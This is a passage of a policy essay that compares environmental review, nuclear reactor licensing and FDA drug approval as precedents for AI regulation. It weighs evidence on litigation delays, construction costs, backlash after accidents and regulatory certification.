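John Ruple and Kayla Race earlier estimated that opponents challenge about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. Those decisions include every categorical exclusion, so the estimate is little help in judging how often opponents sue over power lines or pipelines. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects whose full environmental impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018. They searched legal databases for lawsuits against each project and checked in 2022 whether developers had built it.

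The study found lawsuits against 100 of the 355 projects (28%), and 89 of those 100 faced at least one claim under NEPA. Litigation rates varied widely by project type.

| Type of project | Projects in sample | Average length of review | Share that opponents sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 years | 64% |
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 years | 56% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 years | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 3.8 years | 31% |
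| New highways | 31 | 9.6 years | 26% |

Bennon and Wilson suggest that financing partly explains why sectors with shorter reviews face more lawsuits. Private investors in a solar farm lose money while they wait, so they push to finish the review and accept the risk of a lawsuit. A highway department spends public money and can keep revising its study until few objections remain. The samples are small, though, and a correlation across sectors can't show that shorter reviews cause lawsuits.

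The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that wants to limit NEPA lawsuits, has measured how long they last. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the average time from publication of the review to the end of the appeal was 4.2 years. This average overstates the time a typical case spends in court, because it includes the months before anyone sued and because cases that reach an appeal are the longest ones. A later study, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds lower-court cases for a total of more than 1,400. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. In 26% of rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to redo some of its work.

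Critics of the law take agencies' 80% win rate as a sign that most suits accomplish nothing but delay, while supporters read it differently. Agencies prepare for lawsuits they expect, so they would also win often if the threat of suits made reviews more careful.

If opponents sue 28% of large projects and the typical case takes 19 months, lawsuits add roughly five months per project on average. The true figure is probably higher because a few cases last very long, although some developers reduce the delay by building while the case continues. Lawsuits probably still add much less time than the reviews, which Liscow puts at more than four years on average. But investors cannot count on the average, because a lawsuit may delay a project for years, and IFP argues that this uncertainty raises borrowing costs for every project.

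*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), compares wind and solar projects that faced lawsuits with those that did not. It covers projects that completed NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Opponents sued over 12 of the 32 solar projects and 8 of the 16 wind projects with full environmental impact statements, and lost most of the cases. Lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and significantly delayed six others. Among projects that began operating, those that faced lawsuits took an average of 41.2 months from approval to startup, compared with 40.9 months for the others.

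That near-tie is weak evidence that lawsuits cause no delay. The average leaves out projects that were never completed, and RFF considers the sample too small for statistical analysis. Among solar projects, those with lawsuits started up about 15 months sooner than the rest. A likely explanation is that many of these projects were on the Obama administration's "fast track", which sped up their review so that construction could start in time for federal loan guarantees.

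Opponents sued over 10 solar and three wind projects on the fast track, complaining of poor studies and too little consultation with Native American tribes. RFF found no new suits after January 2014 against reviews by the Bureau of Land Management, which had run most of the reviews. Opponents may have given up because they kept losing. The agency and developers may also have learned to choose less sensitive sites and talk to local groups earlier.

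### The cost of avoiding a lawsuit

The threat of a lawsuit can change a project even if nobody sues. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, US Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether to write a full environmental impact statement. Liscow quotes an estimate from E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, that about 90% of the detail in these statements is there to reduce legal risk.

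Developers also change what they build. Liscow thinks the paperwork is cheap and that burying a highway or adding walls and parks to satisfy people who might sue costs more. When the government built Interstate 696 through suburban Detroit, it built large plazas over the road to placate local activists. Liscow suggests that a footbridge and cash payments would have cost far less.

Liscow and the economist Leah Brooks studied spending on interstate highways from 1956 to 1993. The cost per mile more than tripled after adjusting for inflation, while the prices of labor and materials barely changed. Rising incomes and home values statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase, and the link between income and cost appeared only after 1970. Brooks and Liscow call the cause "citizen voice", the greater ability of residents, especially wealthier ones, to demand changes. NEPA was one source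 of that ability, but new court doctrines and a stronger environmental movement arrived in the same years, and Liscow accepts that nobody can separate their effects with certainty.

Los Angeles's Century Freeway is an extreme example. Opponents sued soon after NEPA passed, and a court halted the project in 1972, after the state had cleared a third of the route. The parties settled in 1979 on terms that included new housing expected to cost $300 million, compared with an original budget of $500 million for the road. The freeway opened in 1993 at a cost of about $2.2 billion, some of which was due to inflation.

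The burdens of review might be justified if the United States had an unusually clean environment, but in *The law and economics of permitting* (2025), Liscow notes that it ranks only at the 25th percentile among the rich countries of the OECD on Yale's Environmental Performance Index. The index is a crude measure of NEPA's effect because it also reflects energy use, farming and many other things that the law hardly affects. Bennon and Wilson think NEPA has probably been a net benefit to the environment, since an agency that must study alternatives will sometimes choose a better one. Liscow credits it with helping to end the practice of bulldozing city neighborhoods for highways without consulting residents. But many of the projects now under review are solar farms and transit lines, so delaying them can also harm the environment.

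### Staff, grid connections and local rules

The Environmental Law Institute (ELI), a research and education group, argues that NEPA is the wrong target for permitting reform. Its *An "Abundance" of Questions* (2026) reports that only 5% of wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement, and opponents sued over only 1.5%. Developers surveyed blamed environmental regulation for delays at fewer than 15% of projects.

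ELI puts more weight on the wait for a grid connection, now a median of about five years. Grid operators must study each proposed plant and decide which upgrades its owner has to pay for. Developers built only 19% of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2018. About 15% of American counties also ban wind power, solar power or both, and 30% of developers in a 2023 survey named local ordinances and community opposition as key reasons for canceling projects. ELI attributes late reviews mostly to thin staffing, old technology and poor coordination among agencies.

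Timelines that RFF researchers published in its magazine, *Resources*, partly support this. Solar projects with full environmental impact statements completed formal review in about 27 months, half the 54-month average for all federal projects. Yet 11 of 24 solar projects and 6 of 14 wind projects took more than four years after approval to start operating. The researchers mention financial trouble and grid connections as possible reasons.

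But ELI's low percentages may partly be a result of the law. A developer who fears a long review can choose private land, which keeps the project out of the NEPA figures. Long transmission lines have more trouble avoiding federal land and protected rivers, and the shortage of them is one reason new plants wait to connect to the grid. County bans are also veto points, so they fit the general argument that requiring many approvals stops projects, but they are a poor argument for changing federal law, which does not affect most of them.

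Waiting times seem to respond to policy. ELI reports that the median full review took 3.6 years in 2019 and 2.2 years in 2024. The federal government set time limits by regulation in 2020 and by statute in 2023, but ELI cautions that it is hard to tell whether the statute caused the drop.

### The Seven County ruling

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed NEPA in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the line after writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because it found that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra oil drilling the railroad would encourage or at the refining of that oil in other states.

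The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Five justices held that courts must defer substantially to agencies on how deep a review should go, and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as future wells and refineries that it does not regulate. They added that a court need not cancel an approval because of a gap in the environmental impact statement unless the agency might have rejected the project after filling the gap. The other three justices who took part agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

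Opponents lost some of their best arguments about omissions because the ruling shortened the list of things an agency must study. IFP points out, however, that its remark about cancellation does not bind lower courts and that it did nothing about injunctions early in a case. Liscow found few specifics in the ruling beyond the facts of the railroad case, so he still wanted Congress to act.

### Duties to study and limits on harm

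Indiana's air permit for Amazon's generators and a NEPA review both protect the environment, but complying with them works differently. An emissions limit gives the operator a number to meet, and a measurement can settle most disputes. A duty to study a project's effects and alternatives has no obvious end, because someone can always name another effect. If outsiders can sue over an omitted effect and a judge can stop the project, the agency's safest course is to keep adding to the review.

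A "CEQA for AI" would pose the same risk. A duty to publish a model's test results is also procedural, but it is fairly easy to complete if the law lists what the company must publish and only a public official can enforce the duty.

Substantive limits are weak when the government doesn't know what to limit. Congress got this wrong when it regulated steamboats in 1838. Engineers can measure a generator's exhaust, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so AI laws will probably rely on procedure for some time.

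Removing the courts altogether also carries a risk. IFP discusses an immigration detention center in Florida, nicknamed "Alligator Alcatraz", for which the government paved 20 acres of a national preserve. A judge found in a preliminary ruling that the government had done no environmental review. If judges could only send the matter back for study, the center would keep operating during the study, and agencies would have less reason to do the study first.

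IFP sets out several intermediate rules. Courts could cancel approvals only in exceptional cases, or only when the error probably changed the decision. Liscow notes that Germany has a similar test, under which the error must be obvious and must have influenced the outcome. A developer could also post a bond and continue building, so that money is available for repairs if the new study finds damage.

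### Liscow's bargain

Liscow sorts reforms by whether they increase the government's power to decide or its capacity to plan. He considers the United States weak on both, because courts can overturn many decisions and thinly staffed agencies share responsibility with one another and with the states. Increasing power alone would let agencies build faster but with less to stop them from building badly, while adding only planners would improve designs but still let opponents delay them in court. His "green bargain" would do both, adding staff and seeking public input earlier in exchange for fewer lawsuits.

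The early input would come from people who would benefit from a project, such as future transit riders, as well as from its opponents. Liscow would not allow lawsuits over the quality of an agency's outreach, because agencies might then focus on protecting themselves against those suits too. In exchange for the early input, he suggests ending NEPA lawsuits over a project once a majority of each party in the state legislature has approved it. Suits under laws that set substantive limits, such as the Endangered Species Act, could continue.

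Such a deal could make permitting both faster and more protective if early talks remove objections that would otherwise reach a court, and some evidence suggests this can happen. ELI describes the Ten West Link, a transmission line between Arizona and California, whose planners moved the route after protests over sacred Indigenous land and a wildlife refuge. The new route followed existing infrastructure, which reduced cost and construction time. The solar fast track suggests that agencies that skimp on consultation can expect more lawsuits. Ruple and Race also found that agencies with longer reviews tended to face fewer suits, though those agencies may handle less controversial projects.

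Liscow in effect claims that planning capacity and limits on lawsuits are complements in both senses. Better-staffed agencies can use greater power more responsibly, and a bill that gives the public something in return for limiting lawsuits should meet less resistance. The limits would be more durable than the planning capacity, however, because they last until Congress repeals them, while planning staff depend on a budget that Congress can cut in any year. People who give up the right to sue would be relying on future budgets for the planning they were promised in exchange.

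## Nuclear power licensing

A company that wants to build a nuclear plant in the United States needs a license that is both a building permit and a judgment about safety, so one decision involves both speed and strictness. Both sides of the AI debate cite the industry's history. Egan and colleagues and the Just Security writers say accidents ruined the industry, while others blame the rules. AEI's *Can America build nuclear again?*, for example, calls the growth of American construction costs "a policy choice", because some other countries avoided it.

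### How a reactor gets its license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally licenses nuclear plants in two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary design and an analysis of what could go wrong at the site. NRC staff question the company, then write a safety evaluation and an environmental review before the agency decides. When the plant is nearly finished, the company needs an operating license before it can load fuel. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for both approvals at once.

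The two-step route leaves years in which the rules can change. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, new standards in the 1970s and 1980s forced builders, in the worst cases, to redo work during construction. Cato also notes that some of the standards were responses to real events, such as a 1975 fire that burned cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Delay is especially costly for a reactor because its owner borrows billions of dollars before selling any electricity. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of a project becomes a debt of $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten.

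Fixed limits cap the radiation dose that workers and the public may receive from a working plant. Operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits.

Critics say ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") has no stopping point. An engineer can tell when a design meets a fixed limit, but what counts as reasonable can depend on what the operator can afford. If a better design saves money, a regulator could argue that the savings make more shielding reasonable, and requirements could rise until nuclear power costs as much as its competitors. Environmental review is similarly open-ended.

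The criticism of ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," is weaker as an explanation of what reactors cost. NRC rules from 1975 set a stopping point for reducing radioactive releases. They require companies to add equipment only while it lowers the surrounding population's total dose for less than $1,000 per person-rem (one rem of dose to one person). ALARA also mostly concerns radiation during normal operation, while much of the extra construction cost came from inspection, paperwork and redesign, a good part of it meant to prevent accidents. Neither of the two main cost studies estimates how much of the cost is due to ALARA.

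### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

Reactor orders had already fallen before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. This suggests that the accident did not cause the industry's decline.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Construction permits issued | Operable reactors at end of period |
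|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1973 | 196 | 7 | 86 | 42 |
| 1974–1978 | 41 | 46 | 69 | 70 |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 2 | 112 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 4 in 1975. They placed their last order in 1978. They eventually canceled 124 orders, 53 of them (43%) before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

The main cause in the mid-1970s seems to have been slower growth in electricity demand. According to Koomey and Nate Hultman's essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s and by about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities like to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but they had 27% more in 1974 and 30% to 41% more for the next decade. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities deferred about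 half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, as their finances worsened and they lowered their demand forecasts.

Construction was also slowing. The fastest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years, and that minimum rose sharply for plants begun in 1973. Some builders had started with as little as 10% of the design complete. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, when many half-built plants needed money. Koomey and Hultman accept that new rules after the accident added cost and delay to plants under construction, but they think the other factors together did more to prevent new orders.

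The timeline is less damaging to the claim that rules ruined the industry, because safety rules were tightening well before 1979. It does weaken any version of that claim in which the response to Three Mile Island ruined a healthy industry. The two readings also overlap, because some of the rules that critics blame were the government's response to the accident. Someone who thinks those rules went too far can count them as an example of backlash.

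### How much of the cost rise came from safety rules

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed accounting. It finds that across 107 American plants, the cost per unit of capacity, excluding interest, rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the industry's total capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper with experience. Later plants cost more than early ones even within the four most common reactor designs.

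Eash-Gates and colleagues then used government data on a standard Westinghouse plant to see which costs rose between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, although the modeled reactor stayed the same. The 1988 edition of that database attributed the increase to the spread of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspections, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

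Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled one part in more detail, the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, the category they tie most closely to regulation, and roughly another 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that was not directly due to safety rules. In one survey, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

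The 30% figure is easy to misuse because it covers only one building, whose direct costs are 3% to 4% of a plant's total. Safety rules also influenced the other categories. Companies wrote new quality assurance programs to satisfy the NRC, and the study counts part of the resulting slowdown as research. The study offers some evidence that the Three Mile Island accident affected construction. The amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour fell steeply between 1979 and 1980, after the accident, and over the whole period it fell five or six times as fast as in construction generally.

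In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and found that the steep American rise was unusual. Costs rose far more mildly in many countries and fell in some places and periods, so they concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Their study compares trends and does not calculate what share of the cost increase came from safety rules. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus writes that American costs surged after Three Mile Island at plants still under construction, about a third of the country's fleet.

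Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that Lovering and colleagues use "overnight" costs, the price of a plant if it were built in a single night, with no interest to pay. That leaves out much of the damage from delay. They also accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively, for instance by ignoring known problems with the French figures.

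### France and South Korea

France and South Korea built most of their reactors in series. France's state-owned utility ordered dozens of similar plants, starting from an American design, and South Korea also began with imported designs before standardizing its own. Both countries required containment buildings, safety analysis and licenses without ruining their nuclear industries, which suggests that strict safety rules alone are not enough to ruin an industry.

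Accounts of French nuclear construction costs differ. Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes them as fairly stable, while Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* lists France among the countries where costs kept rising. Both descriptions can fit a slow increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found lower costs in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model. But when French builders resumed building reactors with a new design at Flamanville, they ran late and far over budget.

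South Korea is the clearest example of falling costs in Lovering and colleagues' data, though independent auditors have not verified most of the country's cost figures. Korean builders have finished reactors faster than the world median since 1990. In 2012 and 2013, South Korea shut down several reactors after investigators discovered that weak checks had let suppliers forge quality certificates for parts.

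Building the same design repeatedly under settled rules probably explains more of the difference than leniency does. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered different plants while the requirements changed. This supports the argument that unstable rules hinder construction, but gives little support to the idea that a strict standard, known in advance, stops an industry from building.

### What Chernobyl changed

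The best evidence for the backlash argument comes from the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union in April 1986. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and measured how many operating reactors each one gained or lost every year. After Chernobyl, average growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical controls. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the other 19, which included South Korea, it fell by zero to 0.3.

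The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), argues that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States. That is unlikely, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident and eventually canceled every one they had ordered after 1973. The number of operable reactors still rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990, as builders finished the last plants, and then stopped rising because almost none were left to finish. The count would have leveled off around then even without Chernobyl.

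The effect may be real elsewhere. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the study, traces the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which an accident could cause quickly. But the comparison is between the years before and after 1986 across all countries, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed worldwide around then. Oil prices collapsed that year, and many rich countries already had more generating capacity than they needed.

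The evidence on how the backlash worked is stronger, because it compares people and companies within the same country. In the 1986 election cycle, donations to congressional candidates from American fossil fuel companies rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms. Before the accident, members of Congress who received such donations were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. Afterward they were less likely to do so, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by a miners' union began giving more speeches against nuclear energy, while members sponsored by other unions did not. Makarin and colleagues conclude that competitors used public fear to win policies they already wanted.

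This history only partly supports the backlash argument in AI policy. An accident at one operator can hurt all the others, even in countries that never used the reactor type that exploded, which is a reason for common rules. But no American safety rule could have prevented a disaster in the Soviet Union. Likewise, a national AI law would lower the chance of a stoppage only to the extent that the triggering accident would happen at a company it covers. This makes the break-even test for delay harder to pass than a simple calculation suggests.

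Backlash can also make a technology less safe. As new construction slowed, democracies kept old reactors running beyond their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues find that such plants have more accidents. They estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life to the extra air pollution that resulted from building fewer reactors. They warn against taking the number literally, and it does not subtract the harm from accidents that might have happened at the unbuilt reactors.

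### Faster licensing since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large bipartisan majorities, including 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, lowered fees for advanced reactor applicants, and made it easier for the agency to hire and pay specialists. Like Liscow's bargain, it combined a push for faster licensing with support for agency capacity.

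President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, went further. It set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and called for the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reconsider its approach to radiation. It also ordered the agency to reorganize and cut staff, though it allowed some functions, such as licensing, to grow.

Approvals have come faster since then. The NRC (2026) granted the Tennessee Valley Authority a construction permit for the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River, after a 14-month review. *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (Newsroom America, 2026) reproduces the agency's announcement of a permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant that will supply steam to a Dow chemical site in Texas. Staff finished the safety evaluation a month early, and the agency met its 18-month schedule.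 The Long Mott permit was the third of the year for an advanced reactor.

Makarin and colleagues give six to seven years as the usual time for NRC approval, but this is a poor comparison for the Texas permit, which allows only construction. The company still needs an operating license. A quick permit also does not by itself make a plant cheap. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young 2026) reports that costs remain high and some projects are in trouble, as one would expect if regulation explains only part of the cost.

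The rules are changing more slowly. The NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in mid-2026 (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finalized its first major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets companies support a license application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the tested reactor's design or site that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

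The most disputed change would end the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC wants to keep its dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which the required protections increase as workers' potential doses approach the limit. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expects little change at existing large plants and faster work on small new ones. The risk is that doses will rise toward the limits, but the NRC expects its other standards and the industry's habits to prevent that.

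Some supporters of nuclear power worry more about the regulator's independence than about any single rule. Jessica Lovering, the lead researcher on the 2016 cost study, writes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political pressure on the regulator could turn the public against the technology. She cites the president's firing of commissioner Chris Hanson without cause and a ProPublica report that a White House efficiency staffer expected the agency to do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". If a reactor approved in this period had a serious accident, opponents could blame the shortened review, whether or not it was at fault.

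Nobody can yet judge the safety of the faster reviews, because the plants that received these permits are not running. So far, the NRC has shown that it can meet a deadline without loosening its dose limits.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Delay adds to a reactor builder's interest costs, and a new rule can mean tearing out concrete. An AI developer can often add a safeguard after training by changing software, but it loses money from delay because a model that waits six months for approval may be out of date when released. Licensing also suits products that stay the same for decades. France could approve one reactor design and build it many times, but AI developers release new models several times a year, so a regulator could not spread the work of one review over thirty years of copies.

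Electricity is the same whether it comes from coal or uranium, so most households noticed nothing when American utilities stopped ordering reactors. People who use an AI system every day would notice if they lost it, which makes an equally long and complete halt seem less likely for AI. Partial bans on particular uses or new data centers look more plausible.

A government can close every reactor in its territory, but it cannot recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded. A strict response after an AI accident would therefore do less to contain the harm, which makes the case for acting beforehand stronger than it was for nuclear power.

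The most important difference between nuclear and AI regulation for the speed of reviews is that the NRC has numerical dose limits. It can shorten a review while outsiders check that the limits have not changed. An AI regulator under pressure to hurry would have no comparable number, so it could lower its standard without outsiders being able to tell.

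## Approval of drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the best-known system of approval regulation in the United States, covering new drugs and many medical devices. The NRC can check much of a reactor design by calculation, but the FDA needs experiments on people, which the company must run and pay for. Economists have studied the effects of FDA approval since the early 1970s, so there is unusually good evidence on how much approval slows an industry, and some on whether a regulator's verdict makes people more willing to use a product.

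### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising molecule on animals, then registers it with the FDA as an "investigational new drug" and begins trials on people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials give the drug to patients to see whether it treats their disease and what harm it does. The FDA's staff and the company agree on "end points", the measurements that determine whether a trial succeeded. A cancer trial might measure survival or, to get an answer sooner, whether tumors shrink.

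The company submits the results, along with manufacturing data, in a huge file called a new drug application. Even after the FDA approves a drug, it can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI* that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A faster review therefore removes only part of the delay.

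Drug patents last 20 years from filing, and companies file early. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz 2007) puts the average time between patent and approval at about eight years, although a company would need some of that time even without a regulator. Since 1984 Congress has let companies extend a drug patent by up to five years to make up for the wait, but the extension does not compensate patients who waited for the drug.

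Congress built this system in stages, usually after a scandal. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the government act against mislabeled drugs already on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than a hundred people, including children, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. If the FDA did not object within a limited time, the company could start selling. Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, the FDA had to approve each drug before it could be sold, and companies had to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

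The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness caused severe birth defects. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from a research group critical of the technology industry, credits the FDA with refusing to approve the drug. A Cato Institute article (2024) disputes this, arguing that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm came to light and might well have approved it. The article also quotes two drug researchers who think the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The FDA could already block unsafe drugs, and the law's main new requirement concerned effectiveness. The disaster thus helped to pass a law that mostly addressed a different problem, so the backlash after an accident doesn't necessarily produce a rule that would have prevented it.

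### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a molecule never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this fall was due to the 1962 amendments. He built a statistical model that closely tracked the number of new drugs before 1962, then used it to predict how many there would have been without the amendments. The model predicted 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency. On that estimate, the amendments reduced the number of new drugs by about 25 a year, or about 60%.

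The law was meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market, and some of the missing drugs would have been ineffective. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, Peltzman therefore compared consumers' gains from having fewer ineffective drugs with their losses from effective drugs that never reached the market. He concluded that the losses were substantially larger.

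The estimate's weak point is its assumption that nothing else changed in 1962. The thalidomide scandal would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. The FDA and others also argued that the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, such as the early antibiotics, had used up the easiest opportunities. But that would have affected researchers everywhere at about the same time, and the rate of new drugs fell much more sharply in the United States than abroad. The law probably explains a good part of the decline, though perhaps not all 25 drugs a year.

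Critics who compared the United States with other countries complained of a "drug lag". The clearest example in Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* is high blood pressure. New drugs for it kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973, but the FDA approved none of them in those years. It approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975. The article credits new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division with later clearing a backlog of blood pressure drugs. They did so under the same statute, so part of the lag came from how the agency worked, not from the standard of evidence.

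Development also became more expensive. Another Cato Institute paper puts the cost of a new drug at $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times what it had been in the early 1960s. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* gives higher figures, from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion in 2005. The estimates clearly count different things, but both rise steeply. The second rise came long after the 1962 law, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

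Costs like these can also shut out newcomers. In his history of American food and drug regulation, Marc Law notes that economists since the 1970s have suspected established firms of seeking regulation to keep out rivals. There is some evidence that lower barriers help buyers. According to Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited*, more companies entered the market and prices fell after the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017. Mulligan calculates that consumers gained more from this than they lost from the weaker incentive to invent new drugs.

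### Does approval make people buy?

According to Katz, before medicines were regulated, the few makers of useful drugs were hard to tell from the frauds. Katz gives the example of the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, which in 1891 promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks. The ball gave off fumes of carbolic acid, which is a poison. A Mrs. Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza, sued and won. The company responded by doubling the reward and claiming to cure eighteen more ailments.

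Katz argues that drugs are prone to the lemons problem, in which good sellers leave the market because buyers cannot judge quality. He doubts that private remedies such as warranties, brand names, doctors' advice, independent certifiers and lawsuits could easily replace a public regulator. An ineffective product can carry a warranty, as the smoke ball did. He also thinks FDA approval benefits the drug industry, because a certified drug is worth more and the prospect of certification may encourage companies to develop new drugs. Katz doesn't measure this effect and presents his article as a starting point for research.

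Certification is useful only if people trust the certifier. If the FDA approved every application, its approval would tell doctors and insurers little. Lovering has a similar worry about political pressure on the NRC. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces much of the agency's power to its reputation. Companies also have reason to maintain a good record with the FDA, because they can then expect quicker approvals. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so its profits depend on future FDA decisions.

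The Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine provides a rough test of whether approval raises demand, because the FDA strengthened its endorsement while the vaccine stayed the same. According to *Building Vaccine Readiness for Future Pandemics*, the FDA authorized the vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and gave it full approval on August 23, 2021, with at least six months of data.

Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, estimated how many vaccine doses Americans would have received without the approval, using the earlier American trend and vaccinations in the United Kingdom during the same weeks. They stopped their count just before President Biden announced a federal vaccine mandate on September 9. In the two and a half weeks after approval, Americans received 36% more doses than the estimate. First doses were 16% below it, about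 1.2 million fewer, while doses that completed a course were 77% above it.

The extra completed courses are poor evidence that approval persuaded reluctant people. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart and Moderna's four, so almost everyone who completed a two-dose course in that period had started before the approval. Many had probably started as the Delta variant spread that summer. If approval had won people over, first doses should have risen, but they fell. Bailey and Wilson suggest that some of the unvaccinated distrusted the government, and that others may have delayed getting a rival vaccine to reconsider Pfizer's.

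Mandates may have had more effect than approval. In Puerto Rico, vaccinations had slowed but rose again after several mandates in July and August 2021, according to *Effectiveness estimates of three COVID-19 vaccines*. By mid-October about 70% of the population had completed a course, a higher share than in any state. Approval and mandates are somewhat connected, since an employer takes less legal risk in requiring an approved vaccine than one with only emergency authorization.

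This is limited evidence against the idea that a stronger form of approval by itself brings in new users. By August, the vaccines had been FDA-authorized for eight months, and the people still unvaccinated were the hardest to persuade. The comparison also doesn't show how many people would have taken a vaccine that no regulator had examined.

### User fees

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, without lowering the standard of evidence. The agency uses the fees to hire more reviewers and, in return, commits to deadlines. It now promises to decide most applications in six to ten months.

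The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to government figures that Katz cites. But approval times for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months.

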